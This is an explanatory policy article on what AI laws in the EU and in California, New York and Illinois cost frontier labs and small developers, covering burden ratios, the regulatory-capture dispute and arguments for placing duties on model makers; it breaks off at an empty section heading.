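# AI compliance costs for small developers and frontier labs, and the effect of shared templates and codes of practice

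## What AI laws require and why the cost depends on a firm's size

AI compliance costs are what a developer spends on staff time, lawyers, auditors, computing power for tests and record-keeping to obey AI laws. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers both AI models and the products that firms build on them. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws for the developers of the most powerful models. Much of the required work costs about the same for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand. Critics therefore argue that the laws shelter the largest companies from competition. Defenders reply that legislators put the heaviest duties on the companies best able to pay for them.

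### Three kinds of firm

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train some of the most capable AI models in the world. Small model developers train their own models with far less money and computing power, or fine-tune another company's model by training it further on their own data. Many small AI firms are downstream providers, which build a product, such as a program that sorts job applications, on another company's model without training it further.

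EU law regulates AI models and AI products separately. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and can generate language, or images or video from text. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, which brings stricter duties. A product is a high-risk system if its use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift. The seller's size doesn't affect this classification, so even a five-person company's hiring software is a high-risk system.

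The American state laws do not cover such product builders. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the California law covers "frontier developers", whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

### Who owes which duty

Six kinds of work account for much of the expense. Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do or tends to do. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model fail or cause harm. Technical documentation is the file on a model or system that its provider (the firm that develops it and sells it under its own name) must keep for regulators. A quality management system is the set of written procedures, roles and records that a firm uses to show that it controls how its product is made. Incident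 reporting means telling an authority about serious failures within a deadline. Outside assessment means paying an independent body to check the other five.

| Duty | Frontier lab | Small model developer, below 10^25 FLOP | Small firm with a high-risk product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Yes | No | Yes, of the product |
| Red-teaming | Yes, in the EU | No | Not by name |
| Technical documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
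| Quality management system | Not by that name; a safety framework does similar work | No | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside assessment | Yes, in Illinois from 2028 | No | Only for some biometric systems and regulated products |

Frontier labs' duties under EU and state law overlap a good deal. Under the AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. For companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, this means "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" and free access to the model for independent external evaluators, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026). California requires a large developer to publish a framework on ten topics, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects unreleased models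 from theft. The developer must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of this almost word for word, but it cuts the reporting deadline to 72 hours and divides the state's cost of administering the law among large developers. Illinois goes furthest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large developer there must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted copy of the audit report, and keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

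A small model developer has much less to do. In the EU it must document its model, give information to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model usually has no obligations as a model provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than one-third of the computing power used for the original training. For a model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 10^24 FLOP, well beyond ordinary fine-tuning. Even above that threshold, the firm need only document its modification. The California and New York definitions seem to have a similar effect, because they cover a developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, computing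 power above the 10^26 threshold.

A small firm with a high-risk product is in a harder position. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*, a law firm's summary, lists a continuous risk management process, checks on the quality of training and test data, technical documentation with prescribed minimum content, and automatic logs that the firm must keep for at least six months. activeMind.legal's *Article 16*, which reproduces the Act's list, adds a quality management system and a conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements.

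That check does not always require an outside assessor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists the types of system that outside assessors may apply to examine, and biometric systems are the only sensitive use on the list. A seller of hiring software therefore assesses its own product, which takes staff time, while a maker of medical devices may also pay an assessor's fees. ACT (2026), a trade association for small app developers, complains that there are too few designated assessors for the coming work. ACT lobbied for lighter rules and has an interest in reporting a shortage, but the European Union acknowledges in the regulation that member states were late in setting up the assessment system, and that the delay made compliance more burdensome than expected.

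A downstream firm cannot document a model it did not train, so it also depends on its supplier's paperwork. The Act therefore requires the supplier of a model and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. If the product is not high-risk, the downstream firm has none of the six duties in the table, but it may still have to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, or mark the images and text that its product generates.

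### Fixed cost, variable cost and the burden ratio

Fixed compliance costs stay the same as a firm's sales or number of users grows, while variable costs rise. Writing the technical documentation for a hiring program takes the same number of hours whether ten or ten thousand employers buy it, but storing its logs costs more with each additional customer. Incident reporting has both fixed and variable costs, because somebody must watch for failures even in a year with few of them, and a product with more users will produce more failures to report.

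The burden ratio expresses the total as a share of revenue:

burden ratio = (F + vQ) / R

Here F is the fixed cost, v the compliance cost per unit sold, Q the number of units and R the revenue. If every unit sells at the same price p, then R = pQ and the ratio is F/R + v/p. The variable part, v/p, is the same at every scale, but F/R shrinks as revenue grows, so the fixed cost accounts for the whole disadvantage of being small.

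In an example with invented numbers, two firms each face a fixed compliance cost of €200,000 a year and a variable cost of 1% of revenue. The firm with €1 million in revenue pays €210,000, or 21% of its revenue. The firm with €1 billion pays €10.2 million, or 1.02%. The large firm pays almost fifty times as much in euros, but the small firm pays about twenty times as large a share of its revenue. Without the variable cost, the shares would be 20% and 0.02%, a thousandfold gap. With both costs, a firm needs revenue above €5 million to keep the total under 5% of revenue.

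Real firms do not all face the same F, and the differences can narrow or widen the gap between their burden ratios. Frontier labs have duties that small firms do not, but these would have to raise the fixed cost of the €1 billion firm in the example to €200 million before its burden reached the same 21%. Some fixed costs also recur with each model or product. A company needs one quality management system but a separate technical file for every high-risk system it sells. Suppose that €50,000 of the €200,000 is spent once per firm and €150,000 is spent on each product. With fifty products, the large firm's fixed cost rises to €7.55 million and its burden ratio to a little under 1.8%, still less than a tenth of the small firm's.

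The law can lower F for small firms too. The AI Act lets a provider scale its quality management system to the size of its organisation, but the system must still meet the rigour and level of protection that the law requires.

Compliance costs also can't be expressed as a share of revenue for a start-up that has none, so some estimates divide them by the investment in the product instead. The two percentages are easy to confuse. For the same firm, a compliance cost of €200,000 could be 20% of its €1 million revenue and 10% of its €2 million development budget.

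The ratio also doesn't show who pays in the end. A firm can pass part of the cost to its customers by raising prices, but a small firm can't raise them much if it competes with a large one. In the example, the large firm could recover its whole compliance cost by raising prices about 1%, while the small firm would have to raise them more than 20% and could lose customers.

### Shared documents and their legal weight

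Four kinds of shared document could lower F by sparing each firm the work of deciding what to record or test. A model card is a short standard document that describes a model, its intended use, how its developer tested it and where it fails. A documentation template is a blank form that lists the facts a provider must supply, such as the Model Documentation Form that accompanies the EU code. A code of practice is a voluntary document that explains how to meet a legal duty. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the law recognises as a way of meeting its requirements.

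In all three states, a developer can meet the transparency report requirement by putting the required facts in a model card. The July 2026 amendments require the Commission to write a simplified technical documentation form for smaller firms, and outside assessors must accept it.

Standards and codes differ in how much protection they give. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in its Official Journal, a firm that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must treat its product as lawful unless they can show otherwise. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. Following standards can also save the fee for an outside assessor, because some EU product laws let a manufacturer skip the assessor if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, the manufacturer keeps that option only if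 it has also followed standards, or equivalent common specifications, for all the AI requirements.

The EU code for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, offers less. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance, and promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods. But under the code's stated objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a company could carry out every measure and still have to defend itself. A lab with a legal department can manage that risk, but a small developer may have to pay a lawyer to estimate it, which restores some of the fixed cost the code was meant to remove.

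Standards are the stronger instrument, but so far they have also taken longer to prepare. The amending regulation lists this delay as another reason compliance has been more burdensome than expected.

### When the duties begin

The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to begin in August 2026, but did not change the duties on general-purpose models. They also favour products that are already on sale. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a firm that has lawfully marketed a high-risk system before the relevant date may go on selling the same type without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. An established seller can therefore put off a fixed cost that a newcomer launching in 2028 must pay before its first sale. The benefit depends on the product, since software that changes often will soon lose the protection.

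In the United States, California's law took effect first, on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York rewrote its law in March 2026 to align it with California's, according to the same firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and Illinois followed in July.

| Date | Law | What begins |
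|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2026 | California SB 53 | Duties on frontier developers |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | The Commission's power to enforce the model duties |
| 1 January 2027 | New York RAISE Act | Duties on frontier developers |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Disclosure statements and incident reports |
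| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Safety frameworks and annual independent audits |
| 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

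## The view that compliance costs protect large AI companies

The Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has argued most prominently that AI laws will help large companies at the expense of start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". In *The Little Tech Agenda*, its founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), write that successful start-ups grow into incumbents, enter politics and try "to pull the rope ladder up behind them". They call the result regulatory capture and describe it as a wall of laws that no newcomer can climb. Marc Andreessen had already applied the idea to AI in a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2023), saying that bad-faith actors had taken over legitimate calls for AI rules to shape the rules in their own favour.

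Appenzeller and Perault (2025) make the argument more carefully in a later a16z essay, *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. They accept that legislators usually have large platforms in mind and do not intend to hurt start-ups. They still expect harm, because start-ups must divert money and people from their products to work through complex rules. They predict "a more concentrated AI market and fewer choices for consumers". This version is easier to defend than the founders' because it does not require anyone to be acting in bad faith.

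The founders offer little evidence for their view. As signs of regulatory capture, they point to high prices and stagnant quality in American education, health care and housing. These problems have several other possible causes, and they are weak evidence of how a documentation duty affects a ten-person software company.

It is also unclear who counts as Little Tech. In its advice on the US government's AI action plan, a16z wrote that all the recent cutting-edge AI products had come from start-ups, which makes sense only if OpenAI and Anthropic are start-ups too. Appenzeller and Perault thought that even a $100 billion revenue threshold would probably separate small developers from large ones. That threshold would have exempted Anthropic in August 2026, when Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, put its revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year.

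### Why the same rule weighs more on a small firm

The main mechanism is the burden ratio, which is compliance cost as a share of revenue. The same fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Start-ups also have other disadvantages that the ratio doesn't capture well.

A large company already employs lawyers and auditors who have done similar work under privacy or product safety law. A start-up has to hire such people or pay a law firm for their time, and when a new law takes effect, many companies want the same specialists at once. If the start-up can't afford them, its engineers do the work. Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, point out that such a company records this time as research and development, so outside analysts tend to underestimate what compliance costs. Wu and Liu were the chief operating officer and chief executive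 of PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle start-up.

Delay also hurts an unprofitable firm more than a profitable one, because the unprofitable firm depends on the money it has raised. Suppose it has €1.5 million in the bank and spends €100,000 a month, enough to last fifteen months. An eight-month wait for approval uses up €800,000 and leaves seven months to find customers or new investors, while a profitable competitor loses only eight months of sales on one product. Eight months is realistic for self-driving vehicles. *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (2021), an earlier article by Wu and Liu, gives it as the minimum time between technical readiness and commercial service in the four areas they describe.

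Delay matters more when the law makes a firm wait for approval. Under the AI Act, a medical device maker may have to wait for an outside assessor, but a seller of hiring software does not have to.

Compliance also takes up founders' time. In a company of ten, it often falls to a founder who also raises money, recruits and sells. If it takes one day a week, the company loses a fifth of the working time of the person it can least easily replace, and this loss is not recorded in the accounts. This is plausible, but Appenzeller and Perault do not quantify it.

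### How a company can profit from a rule that costs it money

Economists have long asked why some industries lobby for regulation that costs all their firms money. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Established firms often prefer that the state restrict entry rather than subsidize them, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it.

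Stigler's theory supports a16z's argument less than it first seems to, because he expected small firms to have more influence in politics than in the market. He thought politicians give weight to the number of firms as well as to their output. His example was US oil import quotas, which gave small refiners more than their proportional share. The exemptions for small developers in AI laws fit that pattern fairly well.

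Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs more. A mandatory product standard can have that effect.

In another invented example, an incumbent has €100 million in revenue and a rival has €4 million. A new rule costs each of them €1 million a year. The rival was making €600,000 a year in profit, so it now loses €400,000 a year and closes. Half of its customers move to the incumbent, bringing €2 million in revenue. Serving additional software customers costs little, so at a 70% margin this adds €1.4 million in profit. With one competitor gone, the incumbent also raises its prices by 0.5%, which brings in another €500,000. Its gains total €1.9 million, which is €900,000 more than the rule costs it.

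The result depends on whether the rival closes and how many of its customers the incumbent wins. If the rival survives, the incumbent loses €1 million. A fixed cost doesn't change what it costs the rival to serve one more customer, so the rival has little reason to raise its prices. If the rival closes but several large companies divide its customers, an incumbent that wins a quarter of them gains €700,000. Competition among the large companies may prevent any price rise, which would leave the incumbent €300,000 worse off after the €1 million cost.

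Costs that grow with sales can help an incumbent even if no rival leaves the market, a point Salop and Scheffman stressed. If a rule adds €3 per customer to the rival's costs and €1 to the incumbent's, and the market price rises by €2, the incumbent earns €1 more on every customer it keeps. But most of the work that AI laws require is closer to a fixed cost, so the protection that a16z describes depends mainly on small firms closing or never starting. Studies of privacy and financial law have looked for that effect in other markets.

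Which large company gains depends on what the smaller company sells. When a start-up that sells hiring software closes, its customers probably move to a large HR software company. The frontier lab that supplied the start-up's model loses that business unless the replacement product runs on the same model. A lab gains more directly if it sells a competing product, or if the rule falls on smaller developers of competing models.

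### The PerceptIn case

Detailed figures from real AI start-ups are rare, and PerceptIn's have circulated more widely than most. They appear in Wu and Liu's paper and in a version of it, *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, in the Harvard student publication Kennedy School Review. PerceptIn ran small self-driving vehicles in several countries. In 2020 it had more than 30 researchers and engineers and 10 business staff, according to Liu's *Critical Business Decision Making for Technology Startups* (2020).

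A European city invited PerceptIn to run a pilot and asked for a plan covering 40 risk scenarios. The company budgeted 20 person-days and $10,000, but the work took 400 person-days and cost $200,000 because every answer from the engineers led to another round of questions. In China, the company spent an unbudgeted $25,000 a month, or $300,000 a year, simulating road situations for a test site. In Japan, it spent $500,000 over more than two years, much of it on publicity to win the government's confidence. Wu and Liu put the average compliance cost of a deployment at $344,000, or 2.3 times the average research and development cost of about $150,000.

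These figures show that a small company can badly misjudge what regulators will ask of it, but they are weak evidence about AI laws. PerceptIn was seeking permission to put vehicles on roads, before the AI Act came into force. In China the expense arose because there were no relevant rules, so the company had to invent its own test plan. The Japanese publicity presumably also helped to sell the service. Wu and Liu do not say how many deployments the average covers. They also have no figures from a large company doing the same work, so the case can't show that a large company would have found it easier.

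They blame the lack of a standard framework and propose a specialised agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, rather than less regulation. Until that exists, they want firms offering "Compliance-as-a-Service" to spread the cost over many start-ups.

In the same article, Wu and Liu run a separate simulation based on assumed income statements for a start-up and a "tech giant", not on PerceptIn's accounts. In it, they triple the fixed part of the compliance cost.

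| | Start-up, before | Start-up, after | "Tech giant", before | "Tech giant", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $20,000,000 | $20,000,000 |
| Fixed compliance cost | $200,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Variable compliance cost (5% of revenue) | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Operating income | $260,000 | −$140,000 | $4,400,000 | $4,000,000 |
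| Operating margin | 13% | −7% | 22% | 20% |

They also assume a gross margin of 40% and other expenses of 12% of revenue. After the 5% variable compliance cost, 23% of revenue is left, so the whole table follows from one line:

operating margin = 23% − F/R

The start-up's margin is 13% when its fixed cost is $200,000 and its revenue is $2 million, and −7% when the fixed cost rises to $600,000. It breaks even at $460,000, so doubling the cost to $400,000 would have left it with a 3% profit margin. The loss therefore depends on Wu and Liu's assumption that the cost triples, and they cite no law that would triple it. They also assume that neither firm raises its prices or cuts other spending. Their "tech giant" is also an odd example, because its revenue of $20 million is well within the EU's turnover limit for an SME.

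The arithmetic is correct and illustrates the burden ratio clearly, but it isn't an observation of any firm. A later commentary in Fortune nonetheless says that an analysis by "Harvard Kennedy School researchers" "found" the swing from 13% to −7%. It also says that PerceptIn budgeted $10,000 for American AI rules and paid more than $344,000 per project. The $10,000 was the budget for the European pilot, the $344,000 is an average over all deployments, and none of the three cases that Wu and Liu describe took place in the United States. The commentary adds that PerceptIn has gone out of business, but gives no evidence that compliance costs were the reason.

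### The dispute over the labs' motives

In the United States, much of the argument is now about whether frontier labs ask for regulation to shut out competitors. Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that they do, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. That October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

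The labs made more ambitious requests in 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development under regulation, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. On 30 November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside the labs, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and measures to pace frontier development generally. Politicians in Washington have shown little enthusiasm. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's September warnings had met political intransigence, and Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had received a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

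Commentators outside the Trump administration are also suspicious of the labs. In the conservative Washington Examiner, Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless the company's revenue keeps growing at its present pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wanted the industry regulated and was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that the company proposing to slow the race was winning it. In the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also favoured regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

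By then, Anthropic had drafted a federal bill and was circulating it in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Sacks, one of its critics, wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected that the draft treats any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a frontier model, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

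Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill was far too weak. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The government would also have to persuade a federal court, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Hashim compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, and objected that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would need no licence and would have to meet no set standards. He quoted Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome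 audit at the lowest price.

The two complaints describe different kinds of regulatory capture. Sacks fears a law that burdens newcomers, while the safety advocates fear one that requires too little of the labs. A single bill could do both by covering many firms and requiring little of each. But if Bullock is right about cheap audits, the draft would be a poor way to raise rivals' costs, because a small developer could buy one too.

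Anthropic has answered both groups. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic eventually wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unimpressed, arguing that a company circulating a bill is showing Congress what it would settle for.

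Kahn reports that Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture by saying Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Amodei said many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most capable models. In his November essay, he added that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

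Sacks was not persuaded and said that a regulator for AI would be like the DMV, the state office where Americans queue for driving licences. Models would wait in line for testing and approval. Kahn sided mostly with Amodei and compared AI with restaurants. He wrote that food safety rules are probably easier for large chains to follow, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it doesn't show how many more restaurants there would be without the rules.

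The motives of a rule's supporters are a poor guide to its effect on competition. Economists' standard example is Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers supported them for profit, but the bans affected legal sellers the same way whichever group had lobbied harder. Sacks has conceded that Anthropic's reasons might be ideological rather than anti-competitive, according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026), but he still called its proposals "excessively heavy-handed".

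*The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that a16z opposes consumer protection because enforcement could hurt the companies in its portfolio. Matt Perault of a16z told Lawfare that the firm wants a level playing field and no special favours. Both a16z and Anthropic have a financial interest in regulation, so dismissing arguments on that ground would rule out both firms' arguments.

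A lab's support for a rule may be weak evidence that it expects to gain from the rule, since it knows its own costs better than outsiders do. But a lab that feared its own technology would support many of the same rules. Later concentration in the AI market would not prove that compliance costs had protected large companies. Amodei argues that the computing power needed to train and run advanced models concentrates economic power by itself, so a few companies could dominate even if compliance cost nothing.

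A rule's effect depends on whom it covers, what it costs them and whether they can stay in business. The California and New York laws add little to a start-up's costs because they have revenue thresholds, regardless of what Anthropic hoped to gain from them. The AI Act's high-risk duties do apply to a five-person company, so a16z's argument is more plausible there.

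## The view that well-designed rules put the cost on firms able to carry it

Most defenders of AI laws accept that a fixed cost is a heavier burden for a small firm. But they argue that legislators choose which firms face it, and that a good law gives the expensive work to companies that can afford it. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, took this position during the negotiations over the AI Act. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology firms, and the sponsors of the American state laws also took it. Defenders disagree about how much relief small firms should get. Consumer groups such as BEUC, which represents more than 40 national organisations, also defend the Act, but they want duties to depend on risk, whatever the firm's size.

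### Models that only rich companies can train

Training a model near the frontier costs so much that a law aimed at such models will mostly apply to rich companies. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the investment in GPT-4 at about €457 million and counted only six companies with models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. It put the cost of complying with the strictest rules then under negotiation at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in each model, and recommended stricter rules than the negotiators were considering.

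Money spent on training is an imperfect sign of ability to pay, because a start-up can spend its investors' money on one large model and have almost no revenue. California's law handles this case with a revenue threshold. Frontier developers below it must report critical incidents and publish a short transparency report, but they do not need a safety framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the committee that "we don't want to place the same obligations on startups" as on Google, Meta or OpenAI.

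The largest developers had also already promised to do much of this work. Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, said the bill turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. If so, the law adds less to their costs than the full price of testing and reporting, and a lab that keeps its promises no longer has to compete with labs that drop theirs.

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, argued that the industry could no longer call such safeguards impossible because Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had just signed the EU code of practice (Gounardes (2025), in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*). Signing the code suggests that a company expects to manage the work, but it shows little about what the work costs or whether a smaller developer could manage it too.

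Sponsors of the California law also saw computing power as a bigger barrier to newcomers than compliance. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action told the hearing that Stanford University had 300 of the specialised chips needed to develop large models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. The law therefore provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that start-ups could use. Access to it could save a small developer far more than a transparency report costs, but work on the cluster starts only once the legislature funds it.

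### Duties on the model's maker

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, would have put almost the whole burden on downstream firms. The 2023 essay *A law for foundation models*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, traces the problem to product safety law, which works well for products with a narrow purpose, such as toasters and toys. A general-purpose model has no such purpose, so the draft did not cover it and placed no duties on its developer. A company that gave the model a purpose, for example by building hiring software on it, would have become responsible for the entire system, including data and design choices that the developer had made and might not disclose.

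Small firms could not have met some of these duties however much they spent. In October 2022, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* pointed out that a firm using a model over the internet cannot inspect the model's training data, complete its technical documentation, or guarantee that its developer managed risks properly. The Alliance added that only a handful of companies could build such models, while hundreds of smaller ones might build products on them.

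An example with invented numbers shows why that ratio matters. A model has 1,000 business customers. If its maker documents nothing, each customer spends 200 hours at €100 an hour investigating the model. If the maker instead spends €300,000 to document and test the model once, each customer needs only ten hours to read the results.

| | Each customer investigates | The maker documents once |
|---|---|---|
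| Cost to the maker | €0 | €300,000 |
| Cost to each customer | €20,000 | €1,000 |
| Cost to all 1,000 customers | €20 million | €1 million |
| Total | €20 million | €1.3 million |

The maker could recover its whole cost by charging each customer another €300, and every customer would still save €18,700. The general formula is:

saving = n(i − r) − D

Here n is the number of customers, i is what each would spend investigating alone, r is what each spends reading the maker's documents, and D is the maker's cost. With these numbers, the duty saves more than it costs once the model has at least sixteen customers. A start-up whose model has ten customers would spend €300,000 to save them a total of €190,000. The argument therefore supports duties on widely used models much better than duties on all models.

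The European DIGITAL SME Alliance made a similar distinction in December 2023 in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*. Germany, France and Italy had proposed that the makers of general-purpose models regulate themselves, and DW reported fears that tough rules would harm European developers such as Aleph Alpha. The Alliance welcomed light rules for start-ups and medium-sized developers but wanted independent assessment of very large models, warning that their makers would otherwise shift responsibility to the firms using the models. It suggested identifying these models by computing power, number of end users and number of business users (the n in the formula).

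When negotiators agreed on the 10^25 FLOP threshold a few days later, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The EU agrees on rules to support the uptake of trustworthy AI* welcomed it and expected it to apply to three American companies. The Alliance also welcomed risk-based rules for products. Before the deal, it had warned that the original definition of high-risk AI might cover up to 58% of AI systems and force many small firms out of the market, but it called the agreed definition precise and limited. It still feared that the Act could hold back innovation if practical rules did not follow quickly.

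Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that rules on the use of AI also hurt the companies that develop models, because they make AI more expensive to adopt. They would rather regulate large developers as companies, for example once a developer's annual spending on AI research passes a set amount. Their main reason is that training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. Their approach would also exempt a small developer whose cheap model was very capable.

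Duties on the maker could backfire if the maker stopped offering the model. The AI Alliance, an industry group backed by Meta and IBM, argued in June 2025 that the RAISE Act would effectively ban the release of large open-source models in New York, and that start-ups would lose models they depend on. For a customer in the example, losing a free model could cost far more than €300. But the AI Alliance's prediction was about a version of the law that New York has since rewritten.

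### Harm does not shrink with the firm

If a faulty program wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant loses the same job whether the seller has ten employees or ten thousand. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) used this reasoning to oppose a Commission proposal to extend the AI Act's relief for SMEs to small mid-caps, which can have almost 750 staff. BEUC argued that these companies can build credit scoring, recruitment and biometric identification systems that affect very many people. It also argued that simpler paperwork and lower penalties would weaken their incentive to invest in compliance and leave consumers with the added risk.

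How many people a firm employs can be a bad guide to how many its software puts at risk. Suppose a ten-person company sells hiring software to 500 employers, each with 1,000 applicants a year. Its errors could affect 500,000 people. A bank with 50,000 employees that builds a program for its own 20,000 applicants puts far fewer people at risk.

The same arithmetic supports some relief. A fixed compliance cost of €200,000 a year comes to €0.40 per applicant for the ten-person company, but €400 per applicant for a newcomer whose software screens 500 people. Relief based on the number of people affected would help the newcomer and keep the ten-person company subject to the full rules. The Act bases relief on staff numbers and on turnover or balance sheet, so both firms could qualify.

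Consumer groups disagree about how the rules should treat SMEs. The German federation vzbv (2025) opposed any exemptions or weaker rules for them and instead proposed clear guidance, model contract clauses and practical tools. These lower a firm's fixed costs without lowering the standard its product must meet. Small firms seem to want this kind of help. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) reports that SMEs responding to a Commission consultation asked for support tools, guidance and simplified compliance rather than legal changes.

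BEUC accepts some relief for what it calls genuine SMEs, but it also says that high-risk systems must comply fully whatever the provider's size. These positions seem hard to reconcile. By April 2026, it had settled on a narrower fallback in its *AI Omnibus* (2026), under which only SMEs without partner or linked companies could use a simplified quality management system.

BEUC also argued that relief for mid-caps would hurt smaller firms, which would face better-resourced competitors with the same privileges. The effect on competition would probably be small, since the Commission estimated that the extension would save mid-caps a total of €2.5 million a year (cited by Niestadt). That is also a modest benefit for taking on extra risk.

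At the California hearing, Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, raised the same problem with the state laws, objecting that dangerous developers with revenue below $500 million would be "under the radar". Wiener replied that smaller developers would still have some duties and that legislators had to strike a balance. His answer is reasonable as long as few companies can train dangerous models without large revenue, but low revenue does not make a developer's model any less dangerous.

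### Assurance for an unknown seller

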